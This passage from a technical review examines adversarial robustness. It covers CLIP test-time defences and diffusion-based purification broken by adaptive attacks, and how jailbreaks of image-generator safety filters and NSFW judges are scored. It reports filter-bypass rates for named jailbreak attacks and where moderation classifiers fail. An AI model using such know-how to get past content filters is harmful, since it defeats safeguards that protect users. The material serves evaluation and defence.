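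Su and Balogh suspected the same cause and changed the attack to test it. On six datasets, ATAC's accuracy was 81.36% against ordinary PGD at 4/255. It rose to 88.74% when they allowed changes of half the full pixel range, which gives the attack more room to reveal the label. With the limit still at 4/255, accuracy was 54.13% when they stopped PGD as soon as CLIP made a mistake and 35.44% when PGD aimed for a chosen wrong label, so ATAC's worst-case accuracy on those datasets at that limit is no higher than 35.44%. The early-stopped attack fooled undefended CLIP as often as the full one did, but it was much more effective against ATAC.

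### When is it fair to assume that the attacker does not know?

Malik and colleagues state that their attacker has CLIP's public weights, class names and prompts but does not know that the user has added a defence. They point out that TTC, AOM, R-TPT and several others make the same assumption, and argue that it reflects practical use because anyone can download CLIP but a user's additions are private.

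Assuming that the attacker doesn't know of the defence is reasonable for attacks that don't target a particular system. Someone might post altered pictures online to mislead any CLIP-based search engine or content filter. That person gets no feedback, and different operators will have added different defences or none. An accuracy of around 60% is then a real benefit, since undefended CLIP would have almost none. The defence requires 14 passes through the image encoder per picture and lowers clean accuracy by about one point.

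Assuming that the attacker doesn't know of the defence is much less reasonable when the attacker has a specific target and can try repeatedly. The RayS result for Anti-adversary came from an attack that used only the model's predicted labels, which many online services reveal to any user. Defences are also hard to keep secret. The code for ReACT-CLIP is public, few defences are well known, and an attacker could prepare one image to work against several of them. Where a mistake could do serious harm, as in moderation or identity checks, a defender should expect someone to make that effort.

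These tests may not represent even attackers who know nothing about the defence. Malik and colleagues used only untargeted attacks, but many real attackers would want a particular label, such as "harmless" for a forbidden picture. Su and Balogh's targeted attack made no use of ATAC's design, yet it removed more than half of ATAC's apparent robustness.

### Adaptive tests of TTC and ATAC

Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on TTC in their supplement. An exact gradient would have to pass through every step of the counterattack, so they approximate the counterattack with a single step:

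$$x' \;\mapsto\; x' + n + \eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\|\phi(x'+\delta)-\phi(x')\|_2\,\Big|_{\delta=n}$$

Here $n$ is the starting noise and $\eta$ is the step size. The attacker runs PGD to find an image that CLIP still misclassifies after this step. Xing and colleagues say the attack may break their defence, but they do not report how much accuracy remains.

Su and Balogh tested TTC and ATAC against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and a budget of 4/255, using two strategies against each. In "Lure", the attacker lets the correction happen but makes it useless. Against ATAC, the attacker makes the embedding shifts line up so that the correction starts, and raises the loss of the corrected result, averaged over random transformations. Against TTC, the attacker looks for an image whose embedding hardly moves under the counterattack. In "Avoid", the attacker tries to keep the correction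 from starting, by scattering ATAC's shifts or by making the embedding move far enough to pass TTC's threshold, while raising CLIP's ordinary loss.

The table gives average accuracy on six datasets.

| Defence | PGD against CLIP alone | Lure | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.46% | 1.28% | 2.78% |
| ATAC | 76.67% | 7.21% | 24.25% |

TTC keeps almost none of its accuracy in tests by a different research group, though one with a competing defence. ATAC loses more than nine tenths of its accuracy in its developers' own tests, so a determined outsider might well push it lower. The measured robustness depends heavily on the attack's design. If Su and Balogh had tried only the "Avoid" strategy, they would have reported more than three times as much robustness. They explain that raising the loss tends to line the shifts up, which works against an attacker who wants to scatter them.

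Su and Balogh regard ATAC's remaining accuracy as non-trivial, and note that the attack takes longer than the one on TTC. It still takes only 0.65 seconds per image. A fairer comparison is with an encoder hardened by fine-tuning, because plain PGD on such an encoder already targets everything the user runs. On the same six datasets and at the same budget, they report average accuracy under attack of 6.8% for TeCoA and 7.6% for PMG-AFT, both trained on TinyImageNet. ATAC under an adaptive attack is therefore about as robust as these two, but its clean accuracy is much higher, at 57.3% compared with 32.5% for TeCoA and 34.1% for PMG-AFT.

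Newer fine-tuned encoders reduce that advantage. TRAG kept 22.18% accuracy under attack at 4/255 and 54.55% on clean images, although on a different set of 16 datasets. Only one test-time defence for CLIP had measurable robustness left after an adaptive attack in these experiments, and it does not appear to beat the best fine-tuning.

Malik and colleagues tested ReACT-CLIP only with attacks designed without regard to the defence, so their evaluation doesn't show how much of the 60% would remain if the attacker took the defence into account. An adaptive attack looks feasible because nearly every operation in ReACT-CLIP apart from the threshold has a usable gradient, and the attacker can average over the noise. Each run of the defence needs 14 passes through the encoder, so such an attack would be slower than plain PGD, but one graphics card could easily run it.

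## Does purifying an input remove the attack?

Purification uses a model of normal data to move an attacked input back towards normal data before classification. The defender doesn't have to predict which attack will come. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. They tested it with ordinary image classifiers, but it changes only the picture, so it could equally stand in front of CLIP. (It can also strip out the changes that artists make to protect their work from imitation.)

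### Adding noise and taking it away again

DiffPure first mixes the attacked image $x'$ with random noise $\eta$:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,\eta$$

This is the same mixture as in Stable Diffusion's training, but with pixels instead of the latent. $t^*$ sets how far the image moves towards pure noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. A diffusion model trained on clean images then removes the noise step by step, from $t^*$ back to 0, and the classifier labels the result.

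For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^*=0.1$. With a standard noise schedule, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An attack at 8/255 can change a value by at most 0.063 on that scale, about a fifth of the typical noise. But the attack keeps 95% of its strength, and its many small changes all push the classifier the same way, whereas random changes mostly cancel. DiffPure therefore relies on the denoising model, which has learned what clean images look like, to remove the rest of the attack along with the noise.

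Too little noise leaves the attack in place. Nie and colleagues proved that noised attacked images and noised clean images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But too much noise also removes the object, and the diffusion model then generates a plausible picture of something else. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise setting $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised accuracy under one attack from 77.43% to 81.40%. With still more noise, accuracy under attack eventually fell too.

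Nie and colleagues also bounded the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean original $x$. With $\delta$ for the attacker's change, and constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, the following holds with high probability:

$$\|\hat x - x\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\,C_2,\qquad \gamma = -\tfrac12\ln\bar\alpha_{t^*}$$

The last two terms grow with the noise and limit the damage that purification itself can do. The bound is smallest with no noise, when it equals the size of the attack. It explains why too much noise is harmful, but it doesn't prove that purification removes any of the attack.

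In the first tests, on 512 CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255, an ordinary classifier with DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64%. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.24%. DiffPure's advantage was larger for attacks unlike those used in adversarial training. Against StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly, robust accuracy was 55.0% with DiffPure and 4.8% for a classifier trained against per-pixel changes.

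### Why the full gradient is hard to get

An attacker who knows about DiffPure needs the gradient of the loss through the purifier and the classifier together. Write $P$ for the purifier, $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image, and $J_P$ for the matrix that records how each purified pixel value depends on each input value. Then

$$\nabla_{x'} L = J_P^\top g,\qquad J_P = J_1 J_2 \cdots J_N J_0$$

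where $J_0$ belongs to the noising step and each of the other $N$ factors to one denoising step. Every denoising step runs a whole U-Net. Standard software stores the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with $N$ and soon exceeds what a graphics card holds. A product of so many matrices can also shrink towards zero or grow out of control. And because the noise is random, the attacker has to average the gradient over many runs.

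Early evaluations avoided the problem with approximations. The simplest form of BPDA replaces $J_P$ with the identity matrix, which ignores what the purifier does to the attacker's changes. Suppose a purifier replaces two neighbouring pixel values with their average, and the loss rises by 3 per unit of the first purified value and falls by 1 per unit of the second. BPDA raises the first input value and lowers the second by the same amount, so the average and the loss stay the same. The true gradient is positive for both input values, and raising both by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.02.

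Nie and colleagues used a better approximation, the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second differential equation, without storing the intermediate results. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves the equation in finite steps, and the resulting errors can make the gradient a poor guide.

### How 71% became 46%

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed the attack's gradients through a shorter version of the defence instead of using the adjoint method. The shorter version removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can differentiate through it directly and use the gradients against the full defence. Under PGD with averaging at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter version.

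DiffPure's accuracy also depended on the attack. It was 63.60% under AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test, and nearly 17 points lower under PGD with averaging. One likely reason is that AutoAttack stops attacking an image after one misclassification, which a random defence can produce by chance. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaging for diffusion-based purifiers, with gradients computed through the entire defence wherever memory allows.

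Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, solved the memory problem differently. They store only the image at each step, then work backwards and recompute one step at a time, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. To counter vanishing gradients, they add a second loss at points along the way:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[a(t)\,d(x_t,\hat x_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$ while noise is being added, $\hat x_t$ is the image at the same level while noise is being removed, $d$ is a distance, and $a(t)$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Raising this loss disrupts the denoising before the image reaches the classifier. Kang and colleagues also keep attacking images that the classifier has already mislabelled, because a randomised defence that gives a wrong answer once may give the right one next time.

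DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, cut DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50 classifier. All nine DiffAttack results for DiffPure are whole multiples of 1/64, so each may come from as few as 64 images, which would give a sampling error of around six points. The agreement with Lee and Kim's 46.84% on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly luck, though the drop in accuracy is far too large to be chance. The two groups disagree more about attacks that limit the total ($L_2$) size of the change. At a limit of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, while Kang and colleagues measured 64.06%.

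Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough of these tests in *ADBM*. They computed gradients through all the denoising steps, took 200 PGD steps per image and averaged 20 runs of the defence at each step. They list the following figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, apparently for classifiers of two sizes.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues' AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 71.29% |
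| Lee and Kim's method | 51.13% |
| Full gradients, 200 steps, 20 runs per step | 45.83% |
| Full gradients, 200 steps, 40 runs per step | 45.64% |
| Full gradients, 400 steps, 20 runs per step | 46.16% |

Doubling the number of runs or steps made no real difference, which suggests that this kind of attack has reached its limit at about 46%. A different kind might do better.

The stronger attack also weakens the case for randomness. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 70.64% with random denoising but only 39.86% with deterministic denoising, and they thought that randomness made the defence harder to attack. Using the stronger attack, Li and colleagues measured 45.83% with random denoising and 41.21% with deterministic denoising. Most of the original gap probably arose because the earlier attack worked poorly against the random version.

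### Training the purifier on attacked images

DiffPure's diffusion model has only ever learned to restore clean images, but at test time it starts from a noised attacked image. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model for the job it actually does. Their method, also called ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model), trains on inputs of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\left(x + \frac{r_t}{r_T}\,\delta\right) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta,\qquad r_t = \frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t} - 1$$

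where $T$ is the step at which purification starts and $r_t$ grows with the amount of noise. At step $T$ the whole attack is present, exactly as in DiffPure's own mixture. At $t=0$ none of it is left. In between, the U-Net learns to predict the noise together with a share of the attack. The attacks come from PGD against the classifier, whose own weights stay fixed.

Li and colleagues tested both purifiers with their strong attack and adversarially trained classifiers with AutoAttack. Training used only attacks with a per-pixel limit of 8/255. The other two columns show results under different limits: 12 for the sum of the absolute changes ($L_1$), and 1 for the Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$).

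| Defence on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with the best result at 8/255 | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

DiffPure originally beat adversarial training at 8/255, but it now trails by 28 points, and ADBM closes only a fifth of that gap. Purification does far better, however, against the two kinds of change that adversarial training did not cover. It makes sense mainly where the defender cannot predict the form of the attack, and less where a per-pixel budget describes the threat well.

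### Purifying the embedding instead of the pixels

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies an image's CLIP embedding rather than the image itself. This is much faster because an embedding has far fewer numbers than an image. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacked and clean images differ much more clearly in CLIP's embedding space than in pixels. But they made those attacked images against undefended CLIP, so the finding doesn't cover attackers who try to make their images look normal.

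Let $u$ be the embedding scaled to length 1, and let $p(u)$ measure how normal it looks. CLIPure takes ten steps uphill, each of the form

$$u \;\mapsto\; u + s\,\nabla_u \log p(u)$$

with step size $s=30$, and rescales the result to length 1 before the next step. It has two versions, which estimate $\log p$ differently. CLIPure-Diff uses a small diffusion model from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, that has learned to produce CLIP image embeddings. CLIPure-Cos simply uses the cosine between $u$ and the embedding of a text with no class name, "a photo of a.".

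Zhang and colleagues originally reported that CLIPure-Cos kept 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, with a ViT-L/14 backbone and no adversarial training. CLIPure-Diff kept 65.0%, and the previous best method in their comparison kept 59.6%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CLIPure-Cos kept 91.1%.

Several details suggested that CLIPure's reported robustness was too high. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 76.3%, so the attack had apparently lowered CLIPure-Cos's accuracy by less than four points. On a dataset of car models, CLIPure-Diff did slightly better at 4/255 than at 2/255, which cannot be true of worst-case accuracy. The evaluation also used only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, both of which need a useful gradient.

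### What the attack on CLIPure could differentiate through

Each purification step already contains a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through the step needs second derivatives. Ignoring the rescaling, the matrix for one step is

$$I + s\,\nabla_u^2 \log p(u)$$

In a revised version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that they had not turned on the software setting that makes second derivatives available. The AutoAttack run could differentiate the classification loss with respect to the purified embedding, but not correctly through the ten steps that produced it. They give two accounts of the fault. In one, only the second-derivative terms were missing, which would amount to using the identity matrix as the derivative of each step. In the other, the calculation stopped at the purified embedding, which would leave no path back to the pixels. Either way, they now say that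 the run was not a genuine adaptive attack and that the robustness came from gradient masking.

A later study retested both versions of CLIPure on 13 datasets using Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.56% robust accuracy, and undefended CLIP averaged 3.61%. On CIFAR-10, the study reports 3.32%, compared with the 91.1% originally claimed.

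The formula for CLIPure-Cos shows why it cannot work. The gradient of the cosine is a combination of the current embedding and the embedding $b$ of the empty text. However many steps the defence takes, the result therefore has the form $p\,u_0 + q\,b$, where $u_0$ is the attacked embedding and $p$ and $q$ are numbers. Its similarity to a class text $c$ is proportional to

$$p\,\langle u_0,c\rangle + q\,\langle b,c\rangle$$

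The empty text is about equally similar to every class, so the second term hardly affects the ranking. In the earlier example, an attack moved an apple's embedding to (0.2505, 0.2695, 0.93). If $b$ is equally close to "apple" and "pear", adding any amount of $b$ still leaves "pear" ahead, as long as $p$ is positive. This also explains why CLIPure-Cos has almost exactly the same clean accuracy as CLIP.

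CLIPure-Diff can move the embedding in other directions, and its robust accuracy averaged 59.9% under Square Attack. But it fell to 0.1% when Zhang and colleagues used BPDA, so an attacker who has the weights can defeat it almost every time. Their revised paper still contains an older table in which CLIPure-Diff keeps 94.6% under BPDA on CIFAR-10, and a summary that calls it "exceedingly robust". The 0.1% takes precedence because robust accuracy can be no higher than the accuracy left by the most successful attack.

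The comparison with adversarial training in the same retest is also unreliable. TeCoA and FARE have exactly the same clean accuracy there as CLIPure-Cos on all 13 datasets, although FARE's average had been 12 points lower in the original experiments. The most likely explanation is that the test loaded the ordinary CLIP weights for all three.

CLIPure-Diff's result under Square Attack may still be informative about attackers who can only query a system. DiffPure shows the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 82.81% accuracy under Square Attack in Kang and colleagues' tests, far more than under DiffAttack. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Li and colleagues measured 92.15% accuracy for DiffPure and 67.23% for the best adversarially trained classifier under Square Attack. Square Attack keeps a change to the image if it helps the attack, but a defence's randomness makes that hard to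 judge from one query. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers might do better.

### Cost per image, and the cost of a proper test

Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10 images with one consumer graphics card.

| Method | Seconds per image | Multiple of plain CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 0.00036 | 1 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 0.00041 | 1.14 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 0.01 | 28 |
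| DiffPure | 2.22 | 6,167 |

At these speeds, 10,000 images take under four seconds with plain CLIP and more than six hours with DiffPure. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use.

Attacking DiffPure takes far more computation than running it. With 200 steps and 20 runs per step, Li and colleagues' attack purifies each test image 4,000 times. At 2.22 seconds per run, that is about two and a half hours per image, or 53 days for 512 images, not counting the time to compute gradients. Processing many images at once shortens this, but the amount of computation explains why these papers test only a few hundred images and why weak attacks went unchallenged at first. Li and colleagues used a 100-class subset of ImageNet because the full dataset required too much computation.

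Using fewer denoising steps avoids much of the computation. With a deterministic sampler, Li and colleagues' DiffPure kept 43.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 with one step and 42.2% with five. The original's hundred steps add at most a few points of robustness, and they make the defence slow to use and very slow to evaluate.

### Should the history make people doubt newer results?

Other defences show the same pattern as DiffPure. Lee and Kim retested ADP and GDMP, two similar purifiers, and DISCO, which uses a different kind of network to restore the image. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first under the original evaluation and then under a stronger or corrected attack.

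| Defence | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |
| CLIPure-Cos | 91.1% | 3.32% |

In every case the first attack lacked a good gradient through the defence, and the later one either computed it or used no gradients. The losses range from 24 to 88 points, so no standard correction would turn a published figure into a realistic one. CLIPure also shows that some of these evaluation problems persisted in 2025. Besides using a faulty attack, Zhang and colleagues list DiffPure at 44.4% in their ImageNet comparison, which matches Nie and colleagues' original result for one classifier, although Kang and colleagues had already reduced that result to 31.25% in 2023.

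So there is good reason to doubt a new purification result until someone has tested it with a well-designed adaptive attack, especially if robust accuracy is close to clean accuracy. Li and colleagues computed the full gradient and averaged over the randomness, so their 47.7% for ADBM is more believable than CLIPure's original 91.1% on the same dataset and budget. But they also developed ADBM, and an outside group might still lower the figure.

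## How is an attack on an image generator scored?

Many different images can match a prompt such as "a red bicycle by a wall", so the success rate of an attack on a generator depends on who judges the images and what criteria they use.

If the attacker only wants the picture to depart from the prompt, scoring the attack requires measuring how far it departs. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe one attack that tries to change the label an image classifier gives the picture, and another that compares a batch of pictures from the altered prompt with a batch from the original. Most of the literature on scoring concerns attackers who want forbidden content, where the definition of success is less obvious.

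### Which conditions count as success

Suppose a generator has a filter that reads the prompt and another that checks the finished image. An attacker who wants a particular forbidden picture needs both filters to let the request through. The image must also show disallowed content, and it must still show what the attacker originally asked for. For attempt $i$, let $F_i$, $H_i$ and $M_i$ be 1 if the filters, the harmful content and the meaning turn out as the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The strictest success rate over $N$ attempts is

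$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,H_i\,M_i$$

If 60 of 100 requests pass the filters, 20 of those produce harmful pictures, and 12 of those pictures match the original request, the strict attack success rate (ASR) is 12%. Counting all harmful pictures, whether or not they match the request, gives 20%, and counting every request that passed gives 60%. Dividing the 20 harmful pictures by the 60 requests that passed gives 33%. Many tests of concept erasure use no filter, so only the content of the picture counts.

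Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* ("NSFW" means "not safe for work"), use yet another denominator, the number of flagged images the unaltered generator produces. Their erasure proportion is the percentage by which erasure reduces that number. If 1,000 prompts produce 400 flagged images before erasure and 100 after, the erasure proportion is 75% and the ASR is 10%.

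Jin, Weng and colleagues measured several of these quantities side by side in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark presented at the ICCV conference in 2025. They applied five published attacks to 400 prompts for prohibited content, such as violence or hate. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, a CLIP-based classifier called Multihead Detector filtered the images, and the larger GPT-4o judged the results. The table gives their figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

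| Attack | Passed both filters | ASR (passed and harmful) | ASR confirmed by people | Pictures matching the original request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% | 30.00% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% | 37.20% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% | 30.09% |
| MMA | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 58.42% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 35.00% |

PGJ gets past the filters seven times as often as SneakyPrompt but produces slightly fewer harmful pictures, though the difference is only five prompts out of 400 and could easily be chance. On another generator, HunyuanDiT, 51.00% of PGJ's prompts passed both filters and only 1.75% led to a harmful picture. A likely reason is that a prompt mild enough to pass the filters often no longer describes anything harmful.

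Jin and colleagues' definition of success also requires the picture to match the original request, but the ASR formula in the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* omits this condition. The table does not show how many of DACA's matching pictures were also harmful and unblocked, so DACA's ASR under the full definition could be anywhere from 0% to 8.25%. The match is also hard to measure. GPT-4o ranked MMA's pictures first for how well they matched the request, whereas BLIP, another image-text model, ranked them fourth of five.

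The human-confirmed rate counts a picture only if GPT-4o and a majority of five annotators both label it harmful. This removes GPT-4o's false alarms but still leaves out any harmful pictures that GPT-4o missed. The close agreement between the two ASR columns therefore suggests that GPT-4o raised few false alarms, but it does not show how many harmful pictures GPT-4o missed.

### Nudity detectors and their thresholds

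According to Chen and colleagues, most erasure methods were originally tested only on nudity. Researchers usually check for nudity with NudeNet, which marks exposed body parts in a picture and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. They choose the minimum score and which body parts count as nudity.

Papers from 2026 use different NudeNet thresholds. *TEA* (2026), which retrains Stable Diffusion's text encoder to remove concepts, uses 0.6 for two sets of attack prompts and 0.45 for a third in the same table. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet raises many false alarms at lower values. An image with a highest NudeNet confidence of 0.7 would count as a successful attack in the first paper and a failed one in the second.

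The choice of which body parts count as nudity can matter even more. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports NudeNet's detections by body part for an image generator of a different type from Stable Diffusion. Of the 1,042 "nudity" detections from the unaltered model, 485 were armpits, 195 were bellies and 31 were feet. The other 331 were breasts, buttocks, genitals and anuses.

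The same paper's figures for UCE, an erasure method, show how the choice of which body parts to count can reverse a conclusion. Total detections fell 38%, from 1,042 to 646, but most of the detections removed were of armpits. With armpits, bellies and feet excluded, detections rose from 331 to 358.

*VisualErase* (2026) uses a stricter rule: an attack succeeds only if female breasts or nipples, genitals, an anus or bare buttocks are recognisable. Swimwear, male chests, suggestive poses and anatomy hidden by strong blur don't count. The judge isn't told which model or attack produced a picture, so it can't favour the new method. This rule is closer to what most people mean by explicit nudity, but it will usually give a lower ASR than a low NudeNet threshold for the same defence.

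### Classifiers, vision-language models and people

Other judges cover more kinds of content. Q16 is a classifier that compares an image's CLIP embedding with two learned text embeddings, one for morally acceptable content and one for unacceptable. It catches some violence and gore, but it was not designed to detect sexual images.

A vision-language model can check an image for almost anything a researcher can phrase as a question. Chen and colleagues ask one whether an image shows violence, for example, and count the image as violent if the probability of "yes" exceeds 50%. *GEM* (2026) similarly uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check for concepts protected by legal rights, but uses NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for gore.

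The wording of the question affects the result. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight judges on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They report the F1 score, which combines missed harmful images and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful images caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses, so a perfect judge scores 1. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 0.61 when simply asked to classify the image as safe or unsafe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with two prompts that included definitions.

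Human annotators also disagree, and researchers often measure their agreement with kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Qu and colleagues' three annotators had a kappa of 0.47. With two equally common labels, that would mean two annotators agree on about 74% of images, although the study also had a third label for unusable images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.786 for two annotators who sorted 400 generated images into safe and unsafe. An automated judge is unlikely to match human labels more reliably than people match each other.

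### How often the judges are wrong

Jin and colleagues tested image checkers on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures from ten generators, all labelled by people.

| Image checker | Harmful images caught | False alarms on harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.43% | 2.90% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.52% | 4.18% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.92% | 4.06% |
| Q16 | 40.95% | 6.35% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.38% | 0.12% |
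| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 3.99% | 0.30% |

GPT-4o did best by a wide margin, but it had the advantage of instructions containing essentially the same definitions of harm as the annotators used, including a broad category for political figures and celebrities. The other classifiers and commercial services apply their own definitions, so some of their misses may be pictures they were never meant to block.

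In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a service called "Moderation API", apparently OpenAI's, agreed with the human labels on 89.2% of images, while OpenAI's tool was 54.2% accurate in Jin and colleagues' test. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter agreed with the labels on 59.0%. A third checker, apparently the Multihead Detector, did about equally well in both studies, at 73.5% and 75.7%. Different definitions of harm or different settings could explain why only the score for OpenAI's tool differed so much, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

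A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless when harmful images are rare. Chen and colleagues had three experts label 8,015 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, of which about 11% showed violence. A judge that never flagged anything would have been 89% accurate. A CLIP-based classifier was 90.7% accurate but caught only 35.0% of the violent images. On nudity, NudeNet was 81.8% accurate, slightly below the 84% for never flagging anything. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked 1,800 detections from a nudity detector by hand and found both misses and false alarms, even on a simplified set of images.

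Detectors trained on photographs also do worse on generated pictures. In Qu and colleagues' test, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual content fell from 0.833 on real images to 0.727 on AI-generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. Detectors often missed unsafe pictures that looked like paintings or combined several images in a grid. When Qu and colleagues turned 17 unsafe photographs into oil paintings and grids, three detectors generally caught fewer of them as the style grew stronger or the grid larger.

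Attackers can also alter the image itself to fool a filter. Qu and colleagues changed pixel values by up to 1% of their range, using the filters' gradients. The vision-language models they could test this way were more robust than the conventional classifiers, and NudeNet was among the most vulnerable.

### What these errors do to a success rate

Let $p$ be the true share of harmful images, $a$ the share of harmful images that the judge catches and $b$ its false-alarm rate. The rate that the judge reports is

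$$r = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

With Q16's error rates from Jin and colleagues' test, a generator that never produces harmful images gets an ASR of 6.35% and one that always does gets 40.95%, so every defence scores between these two figures. Scoring with GPT-4o instead gives a much wider range, from 2.90% to 86.43%, but a true ASR of 1% still appears as 3.7%. Differences of a point or two between strong defences therefore mean little unless people have checked the flagged images.

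Solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{r-b}{a-b}$$

This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new images. A defence may change the style or quality of the images, so a researcher should measure $a$ and $b$ again on a hand-labelled sample from the defended model.

### Many pictures from one prompt

An attacker who can press the button again needs only one success. If each picture succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ pictures is

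$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 10\%$, this is 34% for four pictures and 96% for thirty. The same generator could therefore have a published ASR of 10%, 34% or 96%, depending only on the number of pictures per prompt and whether one success is enough.

Some prompts work far better than others, so pictures from one prompt are not fully independent. Suppose half of the prompts succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average per picture is still 10%, but after thirty pictures only about 50% of prompts have succeeded. To turn a per-picture rate into a best-of-thirty rate, a reader needs to know how success varies between prompts.

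False alarms multiply in the same way. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate flags at least one picture in about 45% of sets of thirty harmless pictures, since $1-0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$, so even a perfect defence would have an ASR of about 45%. Checking the flagged pictures by hand solves most of this problem. For 100 prompts with thirty pictures each, a person would have to look at about 60 false alarms instead of all 3,000 pictures.

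In one of its tests, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) used human labels instead of detectors. For each of ten methods, it generated 2,000 images from 100 prompts with 20 random starting noises each, and five people labelled them. It reports the share of all images that show nudity. This is a sound measure of how often a method fails, but a user who keeps trying would have a higher chance of getting at least one such image.

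### Testing the prompt filter

A prompt filter needs a separate test, because a harmful prompt often produces a harmless picture. Chen and colleagues generated images from 500 prompts that came from the message board 4chan and that a text classifier rated as highly toxic, but only 23% of the images were unsafe. Many of the prompts expressed opinions and described little that a generator could draw.

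Existing collections of harmful prompts are also badly labelled. Jin and colleagues asked people to relabel I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 prompts. The annotators classed 36.3% as safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% as copyright issues, a category missing from the original labels. They classed 2.6% as nudity or sexual content, compared with 17.7% in the original labels. A filter that lets most of I2P through may therefore be working correctly.

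Jin and colleagues tested prompt filters on a combined set of 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 from the MMA attack. A list of forbidden words caught 15.6% of the unwanted prompts. GPT-4o caught 90.8% but also blocked 54.8% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini, given some labelled examples, had the highest accuracy, with 76.6% caught and 6.7% false alarms. OpenAI's moderation service caught 43.8% with almost no false alarms.

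The best choice depends on how common harmful requests are. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, GPT-4o would block 91 of them along with about 5,400 harmless ones, a rate of false alarms that few services could accept. GPT-4o-mini with examples would block 77 harmful and about 660 harmless requests, and OpenAI's service would block 44 harmful and 14 harmless ones.

A filter that catches prompts from one attack may still miss other harmful prompts. A small text classifier based on DistilBERT caught 98.2% of the MMA prompts but only 23.2% of ordinary requests about illegal activities. Another model, Llama-Guard-3, flagged nothing and still had an accuracy of 68.1%, because most of the prompts were harmless.

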